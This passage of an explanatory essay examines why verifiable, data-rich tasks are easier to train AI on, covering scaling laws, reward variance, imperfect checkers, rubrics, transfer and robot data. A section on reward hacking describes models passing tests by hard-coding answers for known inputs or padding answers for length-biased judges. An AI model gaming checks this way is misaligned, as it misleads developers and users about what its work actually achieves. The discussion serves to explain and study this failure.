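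Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured how much time and human help attempts took on a cheap robot arm they had assembled. The arm moved a cube into a tray and out again, so each task set up the other. In its first unattended session, it made 11 attempts in ten minutes, succeeded in six and needed a person's help once. At that pace, one arm would make 1,584 attempts a day, and it would take about 9,100 arms to match the 14.4 million. A hundred arms would need help 14,400 times a day at the same rate. One short session is weak evidence for the exact rates, but a failed attempt at a digital task rarely prevents the next one.

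Pooling experience can work in larger fleets of robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that people first trained with demonstrations and corrections, and that then pooled their attempts at packaging phones. It reports that their success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Local faults occurred every 22 minutes on average but took up only 1.3% of the robots' time. People still had to label each outcome and reset the workspace.

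A good simulator gives a physical task some of the advantages of a digital one. Telrandhe and Sharma cite a system called OmniReset, which trained in simulation, where resets take no effort, and then worked on real hardware without further training. The benefit depends on how closely the simulator matches the real task.

### More data helps, with diminishing returns

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its data, size or computing power grows. For a language model of fixed size, a common form is:

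error = floor + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

Here D is the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words). The floor is the error that more text can't remove, and the rest is the reducible error. To halve the reducible error, a developer has to multiply D by 2<sup>1/β</sup>.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated β at 0.3658, which means that halving the reducible error takes about 6.7 times as much data. It used data points reconstructed from a graph in a 2022 paper, which had estimated β at 0.2849, a value that implies 11.4 times as much data. The 2022 paper's fitting program had stopped too early, and this alone made data look considerably less useful than it was.

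Under the revised fit, the reducible error is 1.06 with a billion tokens, 0.46 with ten billion, 0.20 with a hundred billion and 0.09 with a trillion. Each tenfold increase removes less error than the last. This complicates Wei's question about data, because abundant data that developers have already used explains why AI is good at a task now. For AI to keep improving quickly, developers need a large supply of unused data. A thousand new pages of text would improve AI translation of Tlingit far more than of French, but someone would have to produce those pages first.

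The exponent also differs between kinds of task. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports values from about 0.07 to 0.35 in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data at 0.35, about 225 times as much at 0.128, the value for translation, and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. Better model designs lowered the error in the paper's experiments but did not change the exponent.

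Two tasks with equally large data sets can therefore improve at very different speeds. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that code is easier to predict than ordinary language but requires much more additional data for a comparable further reduction in error. Programming has still been one of AI's fastest-improving skills, so efficient use of data is unlikely to be the main reason, and automatic checking is a more plausible one.

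A single exponent deserves little weight. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) compared formulas that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the formula produced by the standard method. When they extrapolated these formulas to much larger training runs, the predicted computing power needed to reach the same error differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The formulas also predict average error, which is only loosely related to whether a model can complete a particular task.

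For physical tasks, the required precision matters as well. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that robots' failure rate falls as a power law in the number of demonstrations, on tasks such as inserting a peg. The number needed for a given success rate rises steeply as the tolerance tightens:

log(demonstrations) = m ÷ (tolerance − limit) + n

The limit is the finest tolerance at which the formula applies, and m and n are fitted constants. Halving the gap between the tolerance and the limit squares the factor by which precision multiplies the number of demonstrations, so a factor of 10 becomes 100. Also, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), recordings of robot movements are so similar that much of a data set behaves like repeated data.

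### A metric turns attempts into lessons

Under Wei's verifier's rule, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Proportional" can't be literal, because neither quantity has a unit, but Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast to verify:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
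- **Scalable to verify:** many checks can run at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Karpathy's shorter test in *Verifiability* is whether AI can practise the task. The setting has to be resettable, so the system can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one. Karpathy considers verifiability the main cause of jaggedness in AI's abilities. Where a task isn't verifiable, he expects progress to depend on imitation or on skills that carry over from other tasks.

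These two tests give the same result for mathematics but not for plumbing. A pressure test on a pipe joint is quick and gives a number, so the task does fairly well on Wei's properties, which all concern checking the result. It does worse on Karpathy's first two conditions, which concern the attempt itself, because pipe repairs are slow and hard to undo. Wei says iteration speed is critical but doesn't include it in his five properties.

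How easy a task is to verify also depends on what the user needs to know. In Wei's Instagram example, anyone can quickly test whether the site lets them post a photograph, but a few minutes of clicking can't show that the site is secure, because security depends on how it handles every input anyone might send. Training rewards only what the check covers, so training on the quick test wouldn't reward security.

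Many automatic checks only pass or fail an attempt. Let a pass earn a reward of 1 and a failure 0, and let p be the model's chance of passing. The average reward is p, and its variance, which measures how much the rewards differ from that average, is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and training compares each score with the group's average. Attempts that scored above the average become more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and nothing changes. The same is true if every attempt passes. The chance that a group of N attempts contains at least one pass and one failure, as given in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), is 1 − p<sup>N</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. For groups of eight, the results are:

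| Chance of passing | Variance of the reward | Groups with both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

A model therefore learns nothing from a task it never solves, however good the metric is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. The solution was to switch to an easier task. Developers now routinely drop tasks that their model always fails or always passes. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) compares these to exam questions that all candidates get right or all get wrong, which cannot be used to tell who is better.

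The variance is highest when the model passes half the time, so *Prompt replay* (2026) concludes that a training step can achieve the most on problems of medium difficulty. This result is approximate, and a rare success on a hard problem might teach more than another success on a medium one. But according to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), strongly favoring hard problems helps only if they carry at least 2.25 times as much signal as the average problem. Rare successes also make learning erratic. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a model with a low pass rate as getting no signal most of the time and then making an outsized jump.

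Wei's fifth property, a continuous reward, can help here. If two programs both fail but one passes five of ten tests and the other three, a graded score can reward the better program. Grading helps by lifting the average reward above zero when no attempt fully succeeds. It doesn't make rewards more varied for a given average. *SCOPE* (2026) shows that for scores between 0 and 1 with average μ, the variance can't exceed μ(1 − μ), the variance of a pass-or-fail score with the same average. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples also gives a continuous score, but that average is still zero when every attempt fails.

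### Why an easier starting point helps

The variance formula gives one reason to ask, as Wei does, how easy a task is for humans. A model is more likely to start with some successes on an easy task, and reinforcement learning can then build on them.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this with a small language model and a puzzle. The model received a description of a network with ten branches of ten points each, and had to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. It never succeeded, even after training with each of four methods, three of which they had chosen as possible remedies for scarce rewards. When they gave it a smaller network that it could already solve about 20% of the time, all four methods worked.

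When an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five points were mixed in, the model learned the original task too, with no change to the training method. Other easy puzzles did not help, because an easy version has to exercise the skill that the hard version needs. With only two branches to explore, the model learned to try two and stop, and with branches of only two points it learned to look up the answer without searching.

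In this experiment, "easy" means easy for the model. How easy people find a task matters only if it is a good guide to what the model can already do. Competition mathematics is hard for people, but there is a long series of easier problems leading up to it, beginning with school arithmetic, so training doesn't have to start with the hardest ones. Someone using a checklist that covered easier versions of a task would have been less likely to overlook mathematics than someone using a checklist that covered only the task itself.

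### Repeated attempts need a checker

High throughput can help even without further training, because a system can try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.001 on each try, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in n = 1,000 tries. That makes a nearly useless model useful, provided something can recognise the success.

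Without a checker, the gain disappears. Someone who picks one of the thousand answers at random still has a 0.1% chance of getting a right one. An imperfect checker falls somewhere in between. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that picks at random from the answers its checker accepts:

chance of submitting a right answer = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>)

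Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. As the number of attempts grows, the result approaches a ÷ s, the share of accepted answers that are right. More attempts can't take it any higher. For a model with p = 0.001 and a checker that accepts every right answer, the formula gives:

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Success after 1,000 attempts | Highest possible success |
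|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 9% |
| All | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Right answers are so rare here that even a checker catching 99% of wrong answers leaves the system wrong more than 90% of the time, because the wrong answers it accepts outnumber the right ones. To get most of the benefit, the checker has to be wrong less often than the model is right. Lean and a thorough set of tests can come close to that standard, but another language model often can't. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, so consulting more judges would often repeat the mistake.

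The formula for repeated success overestimates how many problems a model will solve, because problems differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, one small model had an average success rate of 27% on a set of 128 MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. A second model struggled with mostly the same problems.

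With enough attempts, at least one answer was right on 98% of MATH problems, but choosing the most common answer gave the right one on only about 43%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar gap. Of 186 geometry problems where a model's default answer was wrong, 79% had a right answer among 16 attempts, but the selection methods picked a right answer for only some of them.

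Long tasks add another difficulty because a check on finished work can be useless for choosing between unfinished attempts, as *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves. For example, a test can show that a program is wrong without showing which of 200 earlier decisions to change.

Throughput doesn't depend on a checker in this way when the extra work consists of different items. A system that translates a million letters is useful even if nobody chooses between several translations of each letter, provided the typical translation is good enough.

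### How the properties overlap

The five questions overlap, so a task that scores well on all of them has fewer than five independent advantages. If a task is digital, a program can usually run both the attempt and the check, and each attempt leaves a record that developers can train on. Being digital therefore helps a task score well on metric, throughput and data. Human ease is supposed to indicate whether a model can get its first successes on a task, and abundant data can also help a model get them.

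*Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* notes that a metric can replace data, but this is true only for some kinds of check. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* separates problems that a program can check directly from those it can check only with extra information, such as an answer key. A program can check a completed sudoku against the rules, but it can check the final answer to a competition problem only if someone has supplied the correct one.

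For problems like the sudoku, the metric can replace data, since a program can create new puzzles and check any number of solutions. Competition problems are scored against answer keys, which are themselves data, so a developer who runs out of solved problems also has no way to score answers to new ones. A rater who answers "yes" to both the data and metric questions for these problems has counted the same collection twice.

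There is also no answer key when someone uses the model on a new problem. The model may have learned a lot from checked attempts in training, but nobody can use a key to pick the best of a thousand new attempts. This is why the gap between 98% and 43% on MATH can exist. Kim suggests partly fixing this by having the system write its own checks as it works. For example, if asked for a program, it can write tests from the description and then search for code that passes them. The tests may be wrong, so the limits on imperfect checkers still apply.

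Throughput and the metric can also make up for a task's difficulty. When attempts are compared in groups of eight, a group is useful only if it contains both a pass and a failure. For a model that passes 0.1% of the time, fewer than one group in a hundred is useful. But 14.4 million digital attempts form 1.8 million groups, and about 14,300 of these are useful. The 72,000 robot attempts form 9,000 groups, of which only about 8,900 are useful even if the robots succeed half the time. The digital task therefore provides more useful comparisons each day, even though its pass rate is 500 times lower.

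These comparisons aren't all equally useful, and the calculation assumes an instant, reliable check in both cases. It still suggests how to rank competition mathematics against plumbing, which the five questions leave open. The ranking depends on how many attempts a system can make, how often they succeed at first and how well they can be scored. Many more attempts can make up for a very low initial success rate, but not for a rate of zero.

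### Whether AI will solve everything it can check

The calculations support the claim that verifiable tasks are easier to train on. Wei's rule also includes the bolder claim that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". His evidence is that AI has already solved most benchmarks. But researchers probably choose benchmarks that seem within reach, so this record doesn't show whether AI will solve verifiable tasks in general.

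If "possible to solve" means only that a solution exists, modern encryption is an awkward case for the claim. Anyone who has a message and its encrypted form can test a proposed key immediately, and the right key exists. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities, and a computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. AI might discover a weakness in the cipher, but the ease of checking keys is no reason to expect that.

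Wei answers this in a passage on P = NP, the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. He writes that the verifier's rule doesn't cover how long AI would take. With unlimited time, trying every key would eventually work. But a rule with no time limit can't be proven wrong, because its defenders can always say that an unsolved task needs more time. The rule is also circular if "possible to solve" means that AI can solve it, because any task AI fails at then counts as impossible rather than as evidence against the rule.

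Elsewhere in the same post, Wei predicts that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. The encryption example doesn't refute this prediction, because the task has no continuous reward to guide a search. A key with one wrong digit typically produces nonsense, just as a completely wrong key does. Most benchmarks also lack a continuous reward, as Wei acknowledges, so this prediction covers far fewer tasks than the slogan does.

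"Solved" also needs a definition. Wei's example of a problem with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of a fixed size, which Google's AlphaEvolve has worked on. A program can quickly check that a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, but it is much harder to check that no smaller one exists. AI can therefore break the record repeatedly without anyone knowing whether it has solved the problem as stated.

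A fair test would fix these meanings in advance. Someone could list tasks that people have already completed at a known cost, that software can check in seconds and that AI can't yet do. After setting a deadline and a computing budget, they could compare the share AI completes with the share it completes of equally demanding tasks that can't be checked quickly. Because people have already done the tasks, nobody could blame a failure on the task being impossible. The test would leave out unsolved scientific problems, where Wei expects some of the greatest benefits, because nobody knows beforehand which have solutions within reach.

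## Training experiments that vary the data or the reward

According to the calculations above, more data, more attempts and a reliable check should all help a model learn. Researchers can test this by training several versions of a model that differ in one respect and comparing the results. The versions rarely differ in only that respect, because one with more data usually trains for longer too, but these experiments still isolate causes better than comparisons of finished products do.

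### Text in a language

The amount of training data affects neural translation systems more than it did the programs they replaced, which pieced sentences together from stored phrases. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn, 2017) found that neural systems did worse than the older programs when trained on little translated text and better when trained on a lot.

Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, ran a similar test on language models. They trained Google's open Gemma 3 models further on 46 languages, using 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 billion tokens per language. Every version then got the same final training on about 264,000 sentence pairs. Translation improved steadily with more tokens, at every model size and in every translation direction tested, but the gains shrank as the amount of data grew, especially for the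 larger models.

Data for one pair of languages also helped with others. The final training of one version used 100,000 sentence pairs. Only 154 of them linked Chinese with a language other than English, yet the model translated well between Chinese and the other languages. Answering Wei's data question by counting only examples of the exact task therefore underestimates how much useful data there is.

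Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, covered more models but did not vary the training data. They had 53 models translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and back, and a panel of language models scored how much meaning survived, from 0 to 1. German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so web share accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between languages. Maltese scored about 0.74 despite a tiny share, possibly because it is an official EU language with many professional translations.

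On the same scores, the average for the languages with the least data rose from 0.33 to 0.51 between models released in 2024 and those released in mid-2026, while the average for the languages with the most data rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The languages with the most data had less room to improve, but they also closed a smaller share of the gap to a perfect score, about 17% against 27%. In this period, abundant data predicted which languages AI translated well, but not which ones it was improving at fastest. If Tlingit behaves like the other languages with little text, AI is behind on it but not stuck, as Founder Collective claims.

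### How often a fact appears

Facts are easier to count than skills, so experiments on recall can link a model's answers to the documents it learned from. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each of thousands of trivia questions, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

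People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion.

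Model size matters as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and used an automatic system to check whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log<sub>10</sub> P + β log<sub>10</sub> S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how much of the training text covered it. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation. In the middle of the curve, a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher, while a topic with ten times as many works scored about 0.08 higher. At those rates, a topic would need roughly 600 times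 as many works to offset a tenfold reduction in model size. These comparisons are between existing models, which also differ in other ways.

More controlled experiments suggest that what a model learns can change abruptly as the mix of training data changes. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented hundreds of thousands of short biographies and mixed them with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% or less of the mixture, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At 20%, the model recalled almost none of the biographies even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

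Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its average error most by storing common patterns of web text, so it doesn't store the biographies until they are frequent enough or the model is larger. They found the same kind of jump when they replaced the biographies with examples of a simple calculation, the slope of a line. Whether data is "abundant" therefore depends on the size of the model and on what else it has to learn. A skill that seems out of reach for a small model may appear in a larger one without more examples.

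### Robot demonstrations

Because robot data is expensive to collect, developers need to know which kind helps most. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes an experiment in which people used hand-held grippers to record a task, such as pouring water into a mug, in 32 different places, about 120 times in each. The researchers trained robots on recordings from different numbers of places and tested them in eight new ones. Performance kept rising with the number of places, but using all the recordings from each place made almost no difference compared with using half. Guided by this result, four people recorded enough material for two further tasks in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new surroundings.

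Robots also need a lot of data to learn a wide variety of tasks. In *GE-Act 2.0*, the AgiBot Research Team (2026) trained versions of a model on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of recordings and tested each on 100 tasks in unfamiliar scenes, with no practice on those tasks. On the main robot, the success rates were 17.1%, 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%, respectively. An extra thousand hours added about six percentage points at the start of this range and less than one at the end. The versions given more data also trained for longer, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

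The team then compared skills within the largest version. Wiping and sweeping involve similar movements, but the robot succeeded at wiping 76.7% of the time and at sweeping 3.3%. The training data contained 824 hours of wiping and 65 hours of sweeping. Across 19 groups of skills, ten times as much data was associated with about seven times the odds of success, equivalent to going from a 10% success rate to about 44%. Some of this association could reflect difficulty, since developers may have recorded more of the easier skills. Progress on single skills was also uneven. The success rate for straightening objects stayed at 0% up to 5,000 hours of data and then reached 30% at 30,000, so a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have predicted continued failure.

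Developers may be able to get some of this data without robots. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of video that people recorded from their own point of view while working with their hands, then gave each model the same further training on robot data. Success in unfamiliar simulated scenes rose by a roughly constant amount each time the hours of video were multiplied by the same factor, and it rose faster when the added hours covered new tasks and places. On physical robots, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success from 20.0% to 30.5% on 20 tasks that the model had not practised.

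Plumbers wearing cameras could supply the missing records of their manual work much sooner than robots could. However, raising the success rate from 20.0% to 30.5% took a lot of video, and most attempts still failed.

Some robot studies measure prediction error rather than success. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that a model's errors in predicting movements fell as its training data grew from an eighth of a 20,000-hour collection to all of it, and that the amount of data mattered more than the size of the model. But the 2024 pouring experiment found that this kind of error often doesn't match how well a robot performs, and the survey *Physical AI* finds no dependable link between the two. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) gives more convincing evidence that more data helps, because it measured success directly on 25 tasks. Success rose on three types of robot as the data grew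 from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

### When a metric replaces human examples

The clearest case of a metric replacing human data is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind. Its predecessor, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from records of expert games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random moves, played against itself, and learned from who won. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues report that after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier program by 100 games to 0.

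They also trained the same kind of network on human games. This version was better at predicting a human expert's moves, but within a day the self-taught version was the stronger player. Training on human games gave the network an early advantage but later limited it, because it was learning to imitate people rather than to win.

Go is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, partly because a computer can simulate it perfectly. A program that plays itself also always has an opponent at its own level, so it wins about half the time, the rate at which pass-or-fail rewards vary most. Few other tasks provide a partner that improves at the same pace.

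DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, brought a similar method to language models in January 2025. It created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a pretrained model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program computes the reward from an answer key or a set of tests. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions at this stage. According to DeepSeek's report, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training.

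R1-Zero used much more human data than AlphaGo Zero. It was pretrained on an enormous amount of text, which is probably why it could solve some of the problems from the start. People also supplied the answer keys, so the reward replaced only the worked solutions. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained the finished model, R1, on a few thousand readable examples.

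Other developers have since used the method more widely. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists reading text in images and counting objects among the newer uses.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, one with rewards and one by copying. Rewards on 5,000 problems with an answer key raised its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 71.6% to 79.8%, while copying 5,000 worked solutions lowered it to 65.8%. But on the harder AIME problems, both methods raised the score from 7.7% to just over 14%. The two versions used different problems and trained for different lengths of time, so this is weak evidence that rewards are better than copying in general.

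### Checkers that make mistakes

Real checkers make two kinds of mistake. They accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, for example because the model wrote a fraction where the answer key has a decimal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat these as two separate error rates. Let f be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and m the chance that it rejects a right one. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, a right answer earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference between them is:

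advantage of a right answer = 1 − m − f

With a perfect checker, the advantage is 1. If the checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the advantage is 0.7, so training still favours right answers but the signal is weaker. When both error rates are 50%, the advantage is zero and the checker gives no useful signal, and when both are above 50%, training would favour wrong answers.

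Cai and colleagues developed two ways to correct the rewards for these error rates. Both improved training, whether the mistakes were artificial or came from real checkers, and one was more stable when mistakes were frequent. Developers need to estimate the error rates first. Cai and colleagues estimated how often correct answers were wrongly rejected by rechecking rejected answers.

This suggests that random checking mistakes do less harm in training than in choosing among finished answers. As the previous section calculated, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of answers is little help in finding one right answer in a thousand. In training, the same checker reduces the average reward advantage of a right answer over a wrong one only from 1 to 0.99, and its mistakes partly cancel out over many attempts, but only if they are random. If a checker always accepts the same kind of wrong answer,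 the model can learn to produce it.

### Rubrics and model judges

Most writing, advice and planning has no answer key, so developers need another source of rewards. They commonly use a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and scores each new attempt. *Writing-Zero* (2025) varies this for creative writing by using a judge model that compares two pieces and critiques them before choosing one. Comparing may be easier than scoring, because picking the better of two stories often doesn't require a fixed standard for a good story.

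Another choice is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time. For a letter to a landlord, a rubric might give three points for stating the fault, two for citing the right clause of the lease and one for a polite tone. A letter that does everything but cite the clause earns four points out of six. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an answer key is a rubric with one criterion, so developers can use the same training method for both. A program can match a number to an answer key, but a person or another model has to judge whether a letter is polite.

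Rubrics can help even with checkable tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when it reaches the right answer. It also reports an experiment in which combining answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

However, a judge model limits what the system can learn. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that ratings from non-experts can't certify expert work, let alone work better than any expert's. A rubric makes the standard more explicit, but someone still has to know what good work looks like.

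### Whether gains from checkable tasks carry over

Whether a task can be scored automatically is a much better predictor of how fast AI will improve at it if skills learned on checkable tasks don't transfer to other work. If they do transfer, AI could improve at writing essays or business plans almost as fast as at writing proofs, even though nobody can score essays or plans automatically.

Yin and colleagues tested this by varying the training questions and the type of reward separately. Each version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 5,000 questions. Some versions trained on mathematics problems, some on a broader set of web questions with known answers, and some on open-ended requests like those people make to chatbots. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model. The table gives scores in per cent. HumanEval tests programming. For AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the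 score is how often another language model judges the answers better than a reference model's.

| Practice and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
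| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

These experiments provide good evidence that gains carry over from one kind of task to another. Training on mathematics alone improved programming by 24 points, although the problems included almost no code. It also improved open-ended answers, producing 45% of the gain from training directly on chat requests on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard.

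But the gains then seem to stop. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained from the same starting point on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. The extra training didn't close the gap, although training on more chat requests kept improving open-ended answers.

The starting point may also make the transfer look larger than it is. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet been trained as an assistant, so almost any practice at answering questions could improve its replies. A finished chatbot would have less room to improve. But the test may favour the reward model, because the models that produced the reward and the final score probably share some biases, such as one towards long answers. Yin and colleagues checked for this on Arena-Hard by adjusting for length and formatting, and the chat version still scored higher, at 77.0 to 62.8.

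The last row of the table fits poorly with Wei's verifier's rule. The version trained on chat requests, without an answer key, did about as well at mathematics as the version that had one. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already recognise correct reasoning. The version with the answer key still did better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% on AIME. Each run took about three hours on a single machine, and most of the improvement in mathematics appeared with 1,000 questions. In training this short, the model may mainly be learning to use skills it already has, which almost any sensible reward could encourage. An exact check may matter more in long training, when the model has to learn things that the reward model hasn't learned.

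Developers can combine the two. Yin and colleagues used an answer key for mathematics and the reward model for chat, and their model scored 81.0 on MATH500 and 76.3 on Arena-Hard, close to the best score on each. Because transfer is partial, a task without a metric should still improve when developers train on tasks that have one, but probably more slowly and with less benefit from each further round of that training.

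### Reward hacking

A model can also earn a reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a developer tests a model's program on ten fixed inputs. The model could pass by writing a program that solves the problem, or one that recognises those ten inputs and prints stored answers. If it solves the problem in 2% of attempts and stores the answers in 8%, four out of five rewarded attempts are hacks. Training then makes both behaviours more likely, and both raise the score.

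A weakness in the check that determines the reward is worse than a random mistake because once a model exploits it, the reward makes the model more likely to do so again. A model is more likely to find such a weakness when it makes more attempts, so the large number of attempts that makes digital tasks quick to learn also makes their checks easier to exploit.

Judges of writing also have weaknesses, and *Aligning Autoresearch* gives a preference for long answers as a classic example. A model trained with such a judge can learn to write more instead of writing better. DeepSeek expected R1-Zero to exploit reward models, so it used fixed rules instead. Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but they restrict training to tasks with answers a program can recognise. A judge that can assess a wider range of work usually gives the model more ways to score well without doing the work well.

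Using several criteria helps, because it is harder to satisfy ten unrelated requirements than one without doing the task. But a model can still neglect anything the rubric leaves out. Developers can also write new tests after training and check whether the model scores as well on them.

Wei's metric question should therefore also require that the metric be hard to raise without doing the work. His "low noise" property comes close to this, but a check can track quality well on ordinary attempts and stop doing so once a model has trained against it. Reward hacking also makes rates of improvement harder to measure. If the published score comes from the same kind of check that developers train on, some of the apparent progress may come from models learning to pass the check without getting better at the task.

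### From one model to a whole field

Most of these experiments used small models, because training many versions of a large one would cost too much. Yin and colleagues mostly used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Shang and colleagues trained had 12 billion. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's results on a narrow subject may be weak evidence about a larger model. *Physical AI* cites a robotics company, Generalist AI, whose models of about 1 billion parameters stopped improving as data grew, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. An experiment on a small model could therefore wrongly suggest that more data no longer helps with a task.

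The experiments also mostly measure how well a model performs at the end of training. *Teach and Grow* (2026) similarly criticizes robot scaling laws for mostly describing improvement before a robot is put to use, rather than how it builds up skills from one job to the next. Even a perfect curve of success against data wouldn't show when a model will reach a given success rate, because that also depends on how fast the data is collected. In the AgiBot experiment, the success rate rose by 27 points as the data grew from 300 hours to 30,000. One person recording 2,000 hours a year would need about 15 years to produce 30,000 hours, while a hundred people would need less than two months.

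The speed of progress across a field depends on how much developers spend on data, how quickly they write new checks and which tasks they choose to work on. None of the experiments varied these factors. A forecaster can learn from the experiments that more varied recordings would make robots better at sweeping, but not whether anyone will pay for those recordings.

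## Whether tasks that are easy for people are easy for AI

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People need no schooling or rare talent to recognise a cup and pick it up, yet machines struggled with it for decades. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox, and it is the main reason people dispute the question of human ease more than Wei's other four.

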